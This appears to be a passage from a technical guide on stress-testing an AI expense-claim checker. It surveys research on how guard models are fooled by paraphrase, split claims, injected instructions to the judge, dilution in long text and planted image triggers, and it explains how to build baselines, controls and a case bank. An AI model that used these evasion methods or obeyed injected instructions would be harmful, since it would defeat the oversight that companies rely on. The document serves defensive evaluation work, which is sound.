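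A vendor could abuse the "disputed" label by looking at the embarrassing passes and deciding that the rule was unclear after all, so the adjudicators must apply the label before they see the checker's verdicts. The tester should also report the number of disputed cases and how many passed. The company pays out on a disputed claim that passes, so an employee who learns to write such claims can profit without counting as a successful attacker. Defining "client" would do more to prevent this than retraining the checker.

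### SafePyramid

Once the reference answers are settled, the tester can measure how often the checker errs when nobody is trying to fool it. SafePyramid, the June 2026 test set from Zhang and colleagues, is for measuring this in checkers that read a policy. It contains 1,000 conversations between users and a chatbot in ten areas, including privacy, fraud and academic integrity. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty, for a total of 3,000 policies with 61,699 distinct rules.

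The easiest policies, at level L0, contain two types of rule. A rule is decisive if the conversation has enough evidence to show whether the chatbot broke it. A distractor rule concerns the same topic, but nothing in the conversation triggers it. For a restaurant claim, a rule about hotel minibars would be a distractor. Level L1 adds the exception rules and conditional rules described earlier, so the checker can no longer judge each rule alone. Level L2 keeps this structure but rewrites the policy around invented concepts and terms, so a model can't rely on what it already knows about privacy or fraud.

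The table shows the share of cases in which each of three models, after reading the whole policy, named every broken rule and no others. The last model is the larger of OpenAI's two open models built for reading policies.

| Level | Rules per policy | Broken rules per case | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16.1 | 5.5 | 54.0% | 58.1% | 38.6% |
| L1 | 28.7 | 6.3 | 35.3% | 30.4% | 2.0% |
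| L2 | 33.0 | 6.8 | 12.9% | 13.7% | 0.2% |

Zhang and colleagues rank GPT-5.5 first among the models they tested because it has the best average on a lenient score that tolerates a small share of missing or extra rules. When the set of rules must be exactly right, Claude Opus 4.7 is level with it, at 35.0% to GPT-5.5's 34.9%. The scores leave out cases that a model refused to judge, which were 7.9% of the total for GPT-5.5. A company would still have to handle those cases, so the scores are a little generous. However, the tests included no models newer than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and newer ones may do better.

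Some of the errors may lie in the reference answers. Language models wrote the conversations and policies, and three models other than a policy's author voted on whether the chatbot broke each rule. Domain experts reviewed random samples, agreed with the votes more than 90% of the time, and removed cases that they found wrong or ambiguous. That is decent agreement for single labels, but exact-set scoring requires every label in a case to match. If only 2% of the labels were wrong, independently of each other, about 28% of sixteen-rule cases would contain at least one wrong label, and a perfect checker would fail them all. Zhang and colleagues also have no human baseline, so it is unclear how many exact sets a trained auditor would get right.

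### Exact sets against pass or block

If a checker judges each of K rules correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it judges all K correctly with probability pᴷ. For the twelve-rule expense policy and p = 0.97, this is 69%. Pass-or-block scoring is more forgiving because a checker that finds only one of three broken rules still blocks the claim. This scoring would reveal little on SafePyramid, where the average case breaks about six rules and the checker needs to find only one.

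Policy length also helps to explain the fall between levels. Zhang and colleagues report a disagreement rate, which is the number of missed and wrongly named rules divided by the number of rules on either the checker's list or the reference list. GPT-5.5's rate is 10.3% at L0, 15.3% at L1 and 30.8% at L2. Combined with the averages in the table, these rates imply that GPT-5.5 misjudged a little under 4% of rules at both L0 and L1, and 6% to 9% at L2. So the drop in exact sets from 54.0% at L0 to 35.3% at L1 may be due more to longer policies than to worse judgement of each rule. At L2, judgement seems to get worse too.

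Feng and colleagues tested models on AdaptiveSafety, their set of 500 compliant and 500 violating cases. GPT-5.2 got 76.1% right on pass or block but only 52.7% on the exact set of broken rules. Their own model, AdaGuard-8B, got 89.5% and 77.1%. For GPT-5.2, the gap nearly disappears on another test set, DynaBench, where it scored 83.1% and 82.9%, probably because violating cases there usually break only one rule.

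Even a pass-or-block score hides something that matters for an attack test. The published precision and recall imply the following error rates on AdaptiveSafety:

| | False passes, as a share of violating cases | False blocks, as a share of compliant cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.2% | 41.6% |
| AdaGuard-8B | 17.8% | 3.2% |

AdaGuard-8B is far more accurate overall than GPT-5.2, but it lets through nearly three times as many violations. A company that chose it for its accuracy would give dishonest claimants a better starting point, though GPT-5.2 would frustrate honest claimants by wrongly flagging more of their claims. Feng and colleagues trained AdaGuard on data built the same way as the test, which probably helps it here. On DynaBench, GPT-5.2 is more accurate.

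The expense checker's pass-or-block result determines whether the company loses money, but the exact set of rule numbers it reports still matters because a wrong number leads an honest employee to fix the wrong thing.

### The whole policy or one rule at a time

Zhang and colleagues also tried asking the checker about each rule separately and combining the answers, as a company could. For gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, the share of exact sets rose from 38.6% to 46.5% at L0, from 2.0% to 42.3% at L1 and from 0.2% to 8.0% at L2. The model could evidently judge many of the rules but couldn't handle thirty at once. GPT-5.5's share rose from 35.3% to 51.5% at L1 but fell from 54.0% to 47.8% at L0 and from 12.9% to 12.1% at L2.

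Part of the gain comes from help that a real checker might not get. In the one-rule tests, the model received the relevant policy context already organised around the rule, so it didn't have to search the policy for exceptions. A finance department could organise the context this way for twelve rules in an afternoon, but it would have to redo the work whenever the policy changed.

Judging rules separately also changes the balance of errors. If the expense checker wrongly reports a violation of each of the twelve rules 1% of the time, independently, and the company blocks any claim with a reported violation, it will block 1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11% of compliant claims. False passes become rarer when a claim breaks several rules, because the checker has to miss every violation to pass the claim. Asking twelve questions also takes more compute than asking one.

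### Whether the verdict depends on the rule

A checker can score well without using the rules. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) examined seven public test sets with simple models that count words in the case and are never given the rules. It measured how well each model ranks violating cases above compliant ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On SafePyramid, word counts alone scored at least 0.90. The paper therefore classes SafePyramid and three of the other sets as unable to show whether a checker uses the rules.

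This is a serious objection to using SafePyramid for yes-or-no verdicts. It is a weaker objection to the exact-set scores, because ranking cases by how suspicious they look is much easier than naming six broken rules out of thirty. But even GPT-5.5 sometimes relies on surface cues. Zhang and colleagues found that it can treat a statement the chatbot quoted or denied as one the chatbot endorsed. An expense checker with the same habit might block a claim because it contains the words "no alcohol was ordered".

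A checker that names the right rule may not have based its verdict on it. Sadhu and colleagues tested LPG, a policy-reading checker built by Li and colleagues. LPG correctly cited the position of the governing clause 91% to 95% of the time, but its verdict barely changed when Sadhu's team replaced that clause with one that permitted the behaviour.

Their remedy is to pair each of two rules with each of two cases, so that neither the rule nor the case alone predicts the answer. For expenses, the tester could write a second version of Rule 8 that allows alcohol only at staff parties, and prepare one claim for wine at a client dinner and one for wine at a staff party. Each claim complies with one version and breaks the other. A checker that ignores the rule gives each claim the same verdict under both versions, so it gets exactly two of the four combinations right, however well it has learned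 what bad claims look like. In the audit, the fast detectors failed this kind of test, while checkers that reasoned step by step passed. The audit therefore gives more reason to distrust small, cheap checkers than large reasoning models.

### The same question in different words

Rewording a question can also change a model's verdict, even when the rule and the facts stay the same. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) put 138 scenarios of legal interpretation to 15 models and varied only the phrasing of the question. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of scenario and model, at least one phrasing produced each answer. One odd result among many phrasings is enough to meet that condition, so the size of some shifts is more worrying. In two versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, negating a question about agreement changed the share of "covered" answers by 44 and 46 percentage points.

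Models may give contradictory answers even when the wording of a question doesn't change. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) reports that when three models were asked the same question repeatedly, each sometimes favored one party and sometimes the other. The models were mostly unstable on different questions, and only 24 questions produced unstable answers from all three. For one model, Gemini 1.5, answers to longer questions were less stable. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of opposite answers found no unsound analysis. These models are old, and current ones may be more stable.

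The expert's finding suggests that some of those questions have no settled answer. A checker that gives inconsistent answers about the prospective customer may only be reflecting a vague policy. But if its answers vary on a claim where two adjudicators independently reached the same reference answer, it is making errors, and an employee can benefit from them just by resubmitting the claim, perhaps with the explanation rephrased. *Prompting from the bench* varied only the question put to the checker, which the company controls, so a separate test is needed to measure how much the claimant's wording matters.

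A tester can measure how consistent the checker's verdicts are by submitting each seed case ten times unchanged, then in several honest paraphrases that the adjudicators confirm have the same answer. The share of cases that get both verdicts shows how often an attacker could get a wrong verdict just by resubmitting or rewording a case. The company should settle the wording of the prompt it gives the checker before this test and keep it fixed afterwards. Otherwise, later results will mix the effect of attacks with the effect of a new prompt.

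### Subtracting the baseline

The false pass rate on plain violations is the baseline for every attack result. Suppose that 10% of non-compliant claims pass as they are and 12% pass after the tester has altered them. The attack added two percentage points, so it is a weak attack on a weak checker. If only 0.5% had passed unaltered, the same 12% would mean a strong attack on a checker that otherwise works well. With b for the baseline and a for the pass rate under attack, the added success is a − b. Dividing by 1 − b gives the net gain as a share of the claims that the checker used to block:

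(a − b) / (1 − b) = (0.12 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) ≈ 2.2%.

The tester should run the plain and altered versions of the same seed cases, because the net change in passes can hide changes in individual results. Suppose 20 of 200 seed cases pass before the attack and 24 pass after it. The attack may have got 4 blocked claims through without causing any passing claims to be blocked, or it may have got 14 through while 10 that used to pass were blocked. If the second happened, the tester should rerun the plain claims, since an unstable checker might produce much the same pattern without an attack.

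A high baseline can also indicate bad reference answers. In Chu's study, unaltered prompts were counted as successful attacks between 31% and 52% of the time, depending on the model, and up to 94% of the time in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts in the adult-content category and found harmless questions, such as how to use dating apps successfully.

The baseline must get as many attempts as the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues showed the effect of extra attempts on Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in Chu's study. They submitted each unaltered prompt 50 times, at a setting that makes answers more random, and counted a success if any of the 50 answers qualified. The success rate was 83%. The best jailbreak in Chu's study, which also had about 50 attempts, reached 88%. The two teams used different graders, so the five-point difference is only approximate,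 but it is far smaller than the 57-point difference between the jailbreak and the single-attempt baseline of 31%.

The same problem arises when an employee is allowed five submissions. If every plain violation has an independent 10% chance of passing each time, 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41% will pass at least once. If instead the same 10% of claims always pass and the rest never do, the baseline stays at 10%. The tester can't tell from a single run which case is closer to the truth, so they have to submit each plain claim five times as well.

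Subtraction isolates what the attack contributes, which a developer needs to know when choosing which weakness to fix. When deciding how many paid claims to audit, the company should use the full 12%, because it loses just as much money on a bad claim that would have passed without the attack.

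## Attacks that work through the submitted text

Subtracting the baseline shows how much an attack adds to a checker's errors, but not why the attack works. To find out why, the tester needs a control case that matches the attacked case in everything except the suspected feature. Suppose the expense checker wrongly approves a claim for wine after the claimant attaches two pages of travel notes. Something in the notes may have misled the checker, or any two extra pages might have had the same effect. Testing the same claim with two irrelevant pages would show which explanation is right.

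An attack family is a group of attacks that exploit the same weakness. Five families work by altering what the checker reads:

| Family | What the attacker changes | The assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise | The wording, encoding, language or medium of a violation | A violation looks like the violations the checker already recognises |
| Splitting | The number of claims or documents that contain the violation | The checker can judge each piece by itself |
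| Addressing the checker | Adds text about how to judge the case | The checker treats everything in the case as evidence and nothing as an instruction |
| Distraction | Adds length or an unrelated task | The checker examines every part of a case equally well |
| Planted triggers | Adds material to somebody else's compliant case | Only violations look like violations |

### Disguise

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested whether rewording chatbot answers changed the verdicts of six open guard models, which check chatbot conversations. They had a language model paraphrase the answers and kept the paraphrases that the same model judged equivalent to the original. They then measured the share of original answers with at least one paraphrase that received the opposite verdict. This share was between 36% and 75%, depending on the guard, for answers the guard had confidently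 rated unsafe, and at most 0.8% for answers it had confidently rated safe.

Rewording therefore helped violations pass much more often than it got compliant answers blocked. The exact figures are uncertain, though. Percentages such as 50, 60 and 75 suggest that the confidently unsafe group was small, and a single paraphrase that changed the meaning was enough to count as a flip. But these paraphrases weren't designed to fool the guards, so a claimant who deliberately rewrites an explanation to get past them may succeed more often.

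Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give all paraphrases of an answer similar scores. The average flip rate fell from 45% to 25% for the larger Llama Guard and from 28% to 9% for the larger Granite Guardian. But when the paraphrases used styles absent from the training, such as legal jargon, both guards changed their verdicts on confidently safe answers more often than before. One version of the training also seemed to achieve consistency partly by rating answers safer generally, which reduced accuracy. Testers should report consistency and accuracy together, because a checker that passes every claim is perfectly consistent.

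A more direct remedy for encoded text is to normalise it, which means converting it to a standard form before the checker reads it. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a fast filter for chatbot prompts that caught only 7% of harmful prompts written in Base64, a common way of representing data as letters and digits. With a decoding step, it caught all 100. But at its normal threshold, the filter missed all 60 prompts that had been restructured using a published attack method. A much lower threshold caught them, though lower thresholds usually block more compliant cases.

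Encoding the text is a poor way to attack the expense checker. Rule 2 requires the claimant to state a business purpose, and an unreadable string doesn't meet that requirement, so "block" is the right verdict whatever the employee bought. Foreign languages and photographs are more useful to an attacker because honest claims include them too. A Hungarian receipt lists wine under its Hungarian name, and that line may be unreadable in a blurred photograph.

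To isolate the effect of language, the tester can prepare four versions of the same dinner claim, with the receipt in English or Hungarian and the client named or not. A checker that can't read the receipt may pass both Hungarian claims, and one that is biased against foreign receipts may block both, so either would get one claim right by accident. To test photographed receipts, the tester can use a typed copy of the same receipt as the control.

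The log should include the text that reached the model after any transcription and translation. If the wine is missing from that text, the conversion failed. If the wine is there but not in the checker's reasons, the model failed to recognise the violation. Normalising the text does not prevent attacks that use rewording, and it introduces errors of its own. For example, a translation error can turn the name of a wine into the name of a dish, which hides the violation even when the claimant has not tried to disguise it.

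### Splitting

An attacker can also spread a violation over several claims, each of which complies by itself. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 on one purchase and $250 in a day. Three $90 purchases on the same day each comply with the first limit but together exceed the second.

An employee could try something similar with Rule 5 by filing a $140 dinner without an itemised receipt as two claims of $70. The first claim complies if the employee files nothing else, but it is part of a violation if a second claim follows for the other half of the dinner. Its text is identical in both cases, so a checker that reads only that claim must give the same verdict in both and be wrong in one. The same goes for the second claim. Kurady and colleagues point out that a more accurate checker doesn't help, because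 the evidence isn't in the text it reads.

This also creates a scoring problem. Adjudicators who see one claim at a time, as the checker does, will correctly find that each half complies, so the tester will record no successful attack. The tester therefore has to treat all the employee's claims over some period, such as a week, as one case with one reference answer. The adjudicators also have to agree that a dinner with two bills is a "single expense". If the checker still reads claims individually, the test will mostly measure a gap in the system's design, though the company still loses the money.

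The usual defence is to keep a running record of earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested a monitor for AI agents on 80 violations that built up over several steps. The monitor caught 69 with its full records and 16 without the accumulated state. In *NEXUS* (2026), a similar monitor caught every critical step in 120 sessions when it had a memory of earlier steps, and none when it didn't. The perfect score is probably partly due to the test sessions following the same four patterns as the monitor's rules.

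Ordinary software can keep the running total. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026), a formal solver does the arithmetic and blocks a transfer of 250 credits after one of 350 because together they exceed the daily limit of 500. The language model still has to group related transactions, which is harder for dinners than for transfers from one account.

Two useful controls are the unsplit $140 claim, which the checker should block, and a pair of $70 dinners with different clients on different days, which it should pass. Without the second, a checker that blocks every repeat visit to a restaurant would appear to have solved the problem. A successful split appears in the log as a series of passes, none of which looks wrong until someone sorts the claims by employee, supplier and date.

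Kurady and colleagues also describe checks that run too early. An employee might get a $70 claim passed and then add a $15 tip to it the next day. The remedy is to check the final amount before payment. They use invented examples and don't measure how well such remedies work.

A running total fails if the company assigns claims to the wrong person or event. Kurady and colleagues mention aliases, multiple accounts and lost records, and two employees could also each claim half of the same dinner. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tested a monitor that compares activity across accounts. It caught 81% to 87% of misuse campaigns and refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A monitor that checked each conversation separately caught 75% and refused something in 2.7% of harmless conversations. The gain is modest, especially since a campaign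 counted as caught if a single harmful request was refused. The threat model for the expense checker covers one employee working alone, so collusion would need a separate one.

### Judging the whole exchange

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers had a similar blind spot within a single conversation, because separate classifiers read the user's request and the chatbot's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two kinds of attack that exploited this separation. Reconstruction attacks scatter a harmful request among harmless material and have the chatbot reassemble it. Output obfuscation makes the chatbot answer in substitute terms that can be meaningless without the request, so a classifier that reads only the answer can miss the harm.

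An expense claim can have the same structure. Suppose the receipt lists "item 14", and the attached restaurant menu shows that item 14 is a bottle of wine. The claim names no client. The receipt doesn't show that any alcohol was bought, and the menu breaks no rule by itself because restaurants may sell wine. The same receipt could be part of a compliant claim if item 14 were soup, so a checker that reads only receipts can't tell the two claims apart, however capable it is.

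Anthropic replaced the separate classifiers with an "exchange" classifier, which reads the answer alongside the request while the chatbot is still writing. According to Anthropic, this more than halved successful attacks by human testers and increased computation by 50%, until a lightweight first stage reduced it again. To find out whether the expense checker needs the same change, the tester can submit the whole claim and then the receipt and menu separately. If the checker blocks the whole claim but neither part, the company shouldn't divide claims between checkers.

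*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a large test of guard models, also found an advantage to seeing more context. On code and cybersecurity, most guards scored higher on conversations than on single statements and instructions. This is weaker evidence because the conversations contained different material, and some may just have been easier to judge.

These attacks can make a chatbot's answers less accurate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* measured how well Claude Opus 4 answered difficult science questions under two of them. The model's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other, so the answer an attacker gets may be wrong. A dishonest claimant doesn't have this problem, because the claimant wants money, and the disguise doesn't reduce the payment as long as the claim stays readable enough to pass.

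Reading the whole exchange doesn't help the checker if the rest of the attack is in an earlier conversation or another account. The extra text can also cause errors.

### Text that addresses the checker

Some attacks leave the violation visible and add text about how to judge it. This text may contain an instruction to the checker, a claim that the writer has authority to approve the expense, or a false claim that the case falls under a different category or policy.

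In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 AI models review 898 papers from two AI conferences, once unaltered and once with a hidden instruction to favour the paper. A person would see an ordinary copyright notice where the software read the instruction. Among papers that each model had originally scored below 8 out of 10, Gemini 3 Flash raised its score for 76%, GPT-4o-mini for 68% and GPT-5.4 for 9.5%. The share that reached at least 8 was 71%, 67% and 2% respectively.

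The choice of model evidently matters a lot, but the comparison is rough because each model had its own set of low-scoring papers. Llama 3.3 70B raised every low score at two of the three conference editions, but it had given only about thirty low scores there. The results also varied by edition. Given the same instruction, GPT-4o-mini raised 96% of its low scores at NeurIPS 2022 and 26% at ICLR 2025.

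Li and colleagues used the unaltered paper as the control. For expense claims, the tester should add a version with a neutral sentence of the same length in place of the attack text, because any added text might change the verdict. The tester can also add the attack text to a compliant claim, which should still pass because the policy doesn't forbid such text.

If the claimant writes that a director approved the wine, the correct verdict stays the same, because none of the twelve rules lets a director waive Rule 8. If the policy allowed such waivers, the company would need to verify the approval, and a checker that accepted a false claim of approval would have a different weakness.

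After a successful attack, the logs may show the checker repeating a phrase from the claim as though it were policy, or citing an exception that isn't among the twelve rules. The checker may also note the wine and the missing client correctly, but still report no broken rule.

The main defence is the trust boundary between policy and case, which *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) sums up as treating reference text purely as data. Marking the boundary doesn't enforce it, but the placement of the attacker's text still matters. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) tested attacks on AI judges and found that the attacks worked considerably better through the system prompt, which holds the operator's instructions, than through user content. The company should therefore never copy a claimant's text into the system prompt.

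Filters that look for embedded instructions are only partly effective. In the same tests, individual filters missed a significant share of attacks that adapted to the model, and combining filters helped but did not solve the problem. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, cites an older experiment in which three detectors missed between 40% and 100% of injected instructions. Training a guard on attacks aimed at guards may work better. *WARD* (2026) reports near-perfect recall for a guard trained this way, while existing guards lost much of their recall, but its developers ran these tests themselves.

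*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes normalising applicants' documents and giving attempted injections a separate score. A separate score would suit the expense checker, because a finance officer could investigate a suspicious invoice without blocking the employee's compliant claim. Normalising could remove the hidden text that Li and colleagues used, if the software reads the page as a person sees it instead of the text stored in the file, but it wouldn't remove visible instructions.

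Some rules don't need a language model. Ordinary software can compare an amount with $75, and nothing the claimant writes in the explanation will change the result. The company would still need the language model for Rule 2, which depends on what the explanation means.

### POLY-GUARD's attack test

Kang and colleagues tested guards against three strategies that add text to a violation. Two of them address the guard directly. In category shifting, the attacker falsely claims that the list of risk categories has changed, and in instruction hijacking, the attacker tries to dictate the guard's output. The third, reasoning distraction, adds an unrelated task to distract the guard.

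The researchers extracted over 1,000 safety rules from more than 150 policy documents in eight areas, including finance, law and human resources. Language models then wrote examples that violated these rules and compliant examples on the same topics. For the attack test, the researchers started from the three strategies and used automated methods to refine the added text based on model feedback.

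The study compared 19 guards on ordinary cases and selected the five most advanced for the attack test. It included only violations that all five had caught before the attack, so the baseline is zero and the attack success rate is the share of these violations that passed under attack. The added text leaves the original violation in place, so there is less doubt than with paraphrases about whether the altered case still breaks a rule.

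| Guard | Plain finance violations caught | Attack success, finance | Attack success, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 77.1% | 3.6% | 19.8% |
| LLM Guard (uses GPT-4o) | 75.6% | 33.2% | 64.5% |
| Aegis Defensive | 60.9% | 42.0% | 67.7% |
| MDJudge 2 | 62.8% | 58.8% | 77.6% |
| Granite Guardian (5B) | 74.3% | 84.2% | 92.8% |

WildGuard and Granite Guardian caught nearly the same share of plain finance violations, but the attacks succeeded more than twenty times as often against Granite Guardian. A company that chose between them by testing only ordinary cases would not have seen this difference.

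All these guards date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. The averages also combine the three strategies, which makes it hard to decide what to fix. A tester of the expense checker should report each strategy separately. Category shifting would need adapting, because a checker that reads the policy has no fixed list of categories. The nearest equivalent is a claim written as if another company policy applied.

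Kang and colleagues also found that guards resisted attacks better when the risks were severe. For rules based on the EU AI Act, attacks succeeded less often on banned practices than on less strictly regulated ones. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a guard that withstands attacks involving serious crimes may still fail on minor violations, such as a $60 bottle of wine.

### Distraction by length or extra tasks

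WildGuard did best in that test, but it missed almost all violations in very long texts. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) placed short violations inside neutral Wikipedia text and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. WildGuard caught 86% of violations at the shortest length and 0.1% at the longest. The average over 15 guard configurations fell from 76% to 25%. Their average accuracy on compliant texts hardly changed, so measuring only false blocks would have missed most of the problem.

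To find out why detection fell, Chen and colleagues ran a control in which copies of the violation filled the whole text, making it long without diluting the evidence. Average detection then fell only from 85% to 68%, a loss of 18 percentage points compared with 51 in the main test. Most of the loss seems to come from the violation making up a small share of the text, and less from length itself.

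A further experiment on six guards supports this. Detection rose from 48% to 70% when the researchers showed the guards only the violation, but fell to 24% when they kept the same amount of random filler instead. Shortening a claim therefore helps only if the relevant part remains.

Expense claims rarely run to 32,000 words, but some guards got worse at much shorter lengths. Llama Guard 3 8B caught 66% of violations at 256 words and 38% at about 1,000, which a travel claim with several receipts could easily reach. OpenAI's smaller policy-reading model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, lost only 15 percentage points over the full range. Most of the guards are small specialised models, but *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) found that three general-purpose models also located harmful sentences less precisely in long, mixed texts.

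Extra tasks can distract a model even when they add little text. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy generally falls when a model has to complete another task alongside the main question. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025) covers deliberate attacks of this kind, including those on models acting as judges.

To separate these effects, the tester can compare a short non-compliant claim with three longer versions, all the same length. One adds irrelevant receipts, another adds an unrelated task, and the third adds only receipts that break the same rule. If the checker misses the original violation only among irrelevant receipts, dilution is the likely cause. If it misses the violation only beside the unrelated task, length isn't the cause. The tester should also vary the order of the attachments, because *Extraneous Cognitive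 Load in Large Language Models* found that scrambling the statements in a problem reduced accuracy even when the problem was still solvable.

A distracted checker's reasons may cover the first few receipts and ignore the rest, or deal mostly with the extra task. Sometimes the checker gives no usable verdict. At the longest length in *LongGuard*, 40% of WildGuard's outputs didn't follow the required format. Chen and colleagues counted such outputs as errors, but in a real system their effect depends on how the software handles them. If it treats a missing verdict as a pass, an attacker can get a claim through just by confusing the checker. Sending claims without a usable verdict to a finance officer prevents this but gives the officer more work.

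An obvious defence is to cut the claim into pieces and check each one. Chen and colleagues combined this with settings chosen by text length, and report an average improvement of 22% for six guards across five test sets. But this recreates the problem of splitting. The checker may block a compliant claim if the wine is on page 3 and the client's name is on page 9, or pass a violation if the two halves of a dinner are on different pages. More pieces also mean more chances to block by mistake, as when each rule is judged separately.

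For expenses, it may be better to extract every purchase into a short table and check that table against the whole policy. This keeps related facts together and removes most of the filler, but any purchase the extraction misses goes unchecked.

### Planted triggers for false blocks

An attacker may also want the checker to block a compliant case. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, August 2026) studies this attack on guards that read images and text together. The attacker, who might be a competitor of the service, publishes pictures of ordinary scenes with changes too small for people to notice. When other people download the pictures and use them in legitimate requests, the guard blocks those requests.

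The threat model gives the attacker white-box access, which is realistic for the open models in the study but much less so for a private checker. The attacker doesn't control what users write alongside the picture, so the attack has to work with requests the attacker hasn't seen.

The researchers tested four guards on 100 pictures from each of two collections, using simulated requests such as image editing and questions about the picture. The guards blocked 76% to 86% of cases when the pictures were altered by the larger of two permitted amounts, and 70% to 81% when they were altered by the smaller amount. They blocked at most 0.4% of unaltered cases, partly because the researchers had replaced requests that triggered a block on the original picture. Attackers could also choose which category of violation a guard assigned, such as violent crime. In tests with two guards, this worked in 77%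 to 81% of cases.

Pictures altered for one guard worked on another only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time. Shi and colleagues consider this useful to an attacker whose own service relies on a different guard. The low rates also suggest a defence, which is to block a case only if two guards of different designs agree. But a violation would then pass whenever either guard missed it, and an attacker who knew both guards might be able to alter a picture to work on both.

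Simple image processing helped only a little. On one guard, the attack's success rate fell from 78% to 71% after standard compression, 67% after blurring and 61% after smoothing.

Receipts are images too, so a company that uses an open model to read them could face this attack. The motive is weaker, since few people would profit from blocking a stranger's dinner claim. Text can trigger false blocks more simply. If a hotel's invoice template contains a notice about its wine bar, a checker that reacts to the word "wine" may block every guest's claim. The hotel might include the notice innocently, but an attacker could add one on purpose.

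The controls are the compliant claim without the planted text and the same claim with neutral text instead. Adjudicators must confirm that the altered claim still complies, because a planted line that looks like a purchase could change the right answer. False blocks will cluster in the logs around one supplier or template, and the checker will cite rules that match nothing the employee bought. False blocks are easier to notice than false passes because the employee has a reason to complain. The tester should therefore compare the log with the claims that finance officers approved on appeal.

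## Building the case bank

A case bank is a maintained collection of seed cases, attacked versions and compliant controls. The tester should plan its contents before writing any of them, because writing attacks and controls as ideas occur will probably produce dozens of clever claims about wine and almost none about late filing.

The plan for the expense checker starts with five seed violations for each of the twelve rules, or 60 in total. Each seed gets a compliant twin, a claim that differs from it as little as possible but breaks no rule. Creating the same eight attack variants of every seed and twin gives 480 attacked violations and 480 attacked controls. With the 120 unaltered claims, the bank holds 1,080 cases.

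### Seeds for every rule

Past claims are the best source of seeds because real employees wrote them. But employees break some rules rarely or never, so the tester has to write seeds for those. Even a large test set can easily have too few cases for some rules. In *BARRED*, a paper on training small checkers for individual policies, Mazza and Levi (2026) wanted to measure accuracy one rule at a time. They started from the test set of DynaGuard, another policy-reading checker, and kept the rules with at least 20 labelled dialogues and at least one violation. Only two of the 278 distinct rules qualified.

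Those two rules had 34 and 22 cases, and Mazza and Levi added more human-labelled cases to bring the totals to 158 and 112. A company can learn almost nothing from the DynaGuard set about whether a checker applies a particular rule correctly, though the set may still be a fair test of how well a checker handles unfamiliar rules in general.

Five seeds per rule are also too few to pass that filter. Having forty attacked violations per rule doesn't solve this, because they are eight versions of each of the same five claims. If the checker has a blind spot for one claim, it may miss all eight versions. A company that worries most about Rule 8 should write more seeds for that rule rather than more variants of the seeds it has.

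Each seed also has to be a violation that an attacker could plausibly submit. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study for the safety research organisation FAR.AI, dealt with this when testing the safeguards of leading chatbots. The tests required attack goals, meaning harmful requests that a chatbot should refuse. An AI model drafted 15 for each of 30 topics, and other models rated them. The researchers chose six per topic and sent the resulting 180 to outside specialists.

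Two specialists rated each goal on whether it made technical sense, whether it served harm beyond ordinary legitimate uses, and whether someone could reword it to sound harmless without changing its substance. The researchers revised the goals that fell short. They wanted to exclude requests that were harmful only because the writer stated a bad intention, since a real attacker would leave that out. The specialists agreed with each other less in two of the five subject areas, where the material overlaps with legitimate work. Timm and colleagues also used 180 plainer goals that no specialist reviewed.

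Expense claims need the same precaution. A claim that reads "dinner with my brother, who is not really a client" clearly breaks Rule 8, but no dishonest employee would admit that the brother is not a client. Without that admission, nothing in the claim reveals the violation. A better seed has wine on the receipt and no client in the claim. The violation then remains however the employee rewords the explanation, unless they invent a client. Under the threat model, invented clients are left to calendar checks.

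### Compliant twins

The twin of that seed is the same dinner and wine, but with a client named in the claim. For Rule 5, the seed might be a $90 dinner with only a card slip, and its twin would be the same dinner with an itemised receipt. A smaller difference between seed and twin makes it harder for a checker to judge both correctly for the wrong reason.

Harmless twins expose a checker that scores well by blocking everything odd. *SingGuard*, which describes Ant Group's policy-reading checker for text and images, warns that many test sets contain too little harmless material on sensitive subjects to reveal this. Its own test set has 10,697 unsafe images and 29,966 harmless ones on sensitive subjects. LLaVAShield caught 99.2% of the unsafe images, more than any other model in the comparison, so a test that used only those images would have ranked it first. But its published precision implies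 that it also blocked about 68% of the harmless ones. LLaVAShield is designed for conversations that include images, so lone images may be an unfair test.

The tester should attack the safe twins as well as the violations. Kang and colleagues attacked only the violations in POLY-GUARD, so WildGuard's low attack success rate is hard to interpret. The guard may have detected the violations despite the added text, or it may have blocked them because the added text looked suspicious. Attacking the safe twins too would have shown which explanation was right.

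A false block caused by a Hungarian receipt affects every honest employee who travels to Budapest. False blocks matter less when the attack adds something honest claims almost never contain, such as an instruction to the checker. The tester should therefore report false blocks separately for each variant and weight them by how often honest claims have the same feature.

Twins change the claim but keep the policy. *SingGuard* describes the reverse, in which the developers kept the content, edited the rules and worked out the correct verdict again. They widened or narrowed a rule, added an exemption, or changed the evidence a rule required. The test they built this way has 2,000 cases, 500 for each combination of old and new verdict, and each policy includes some rules that don't apply.

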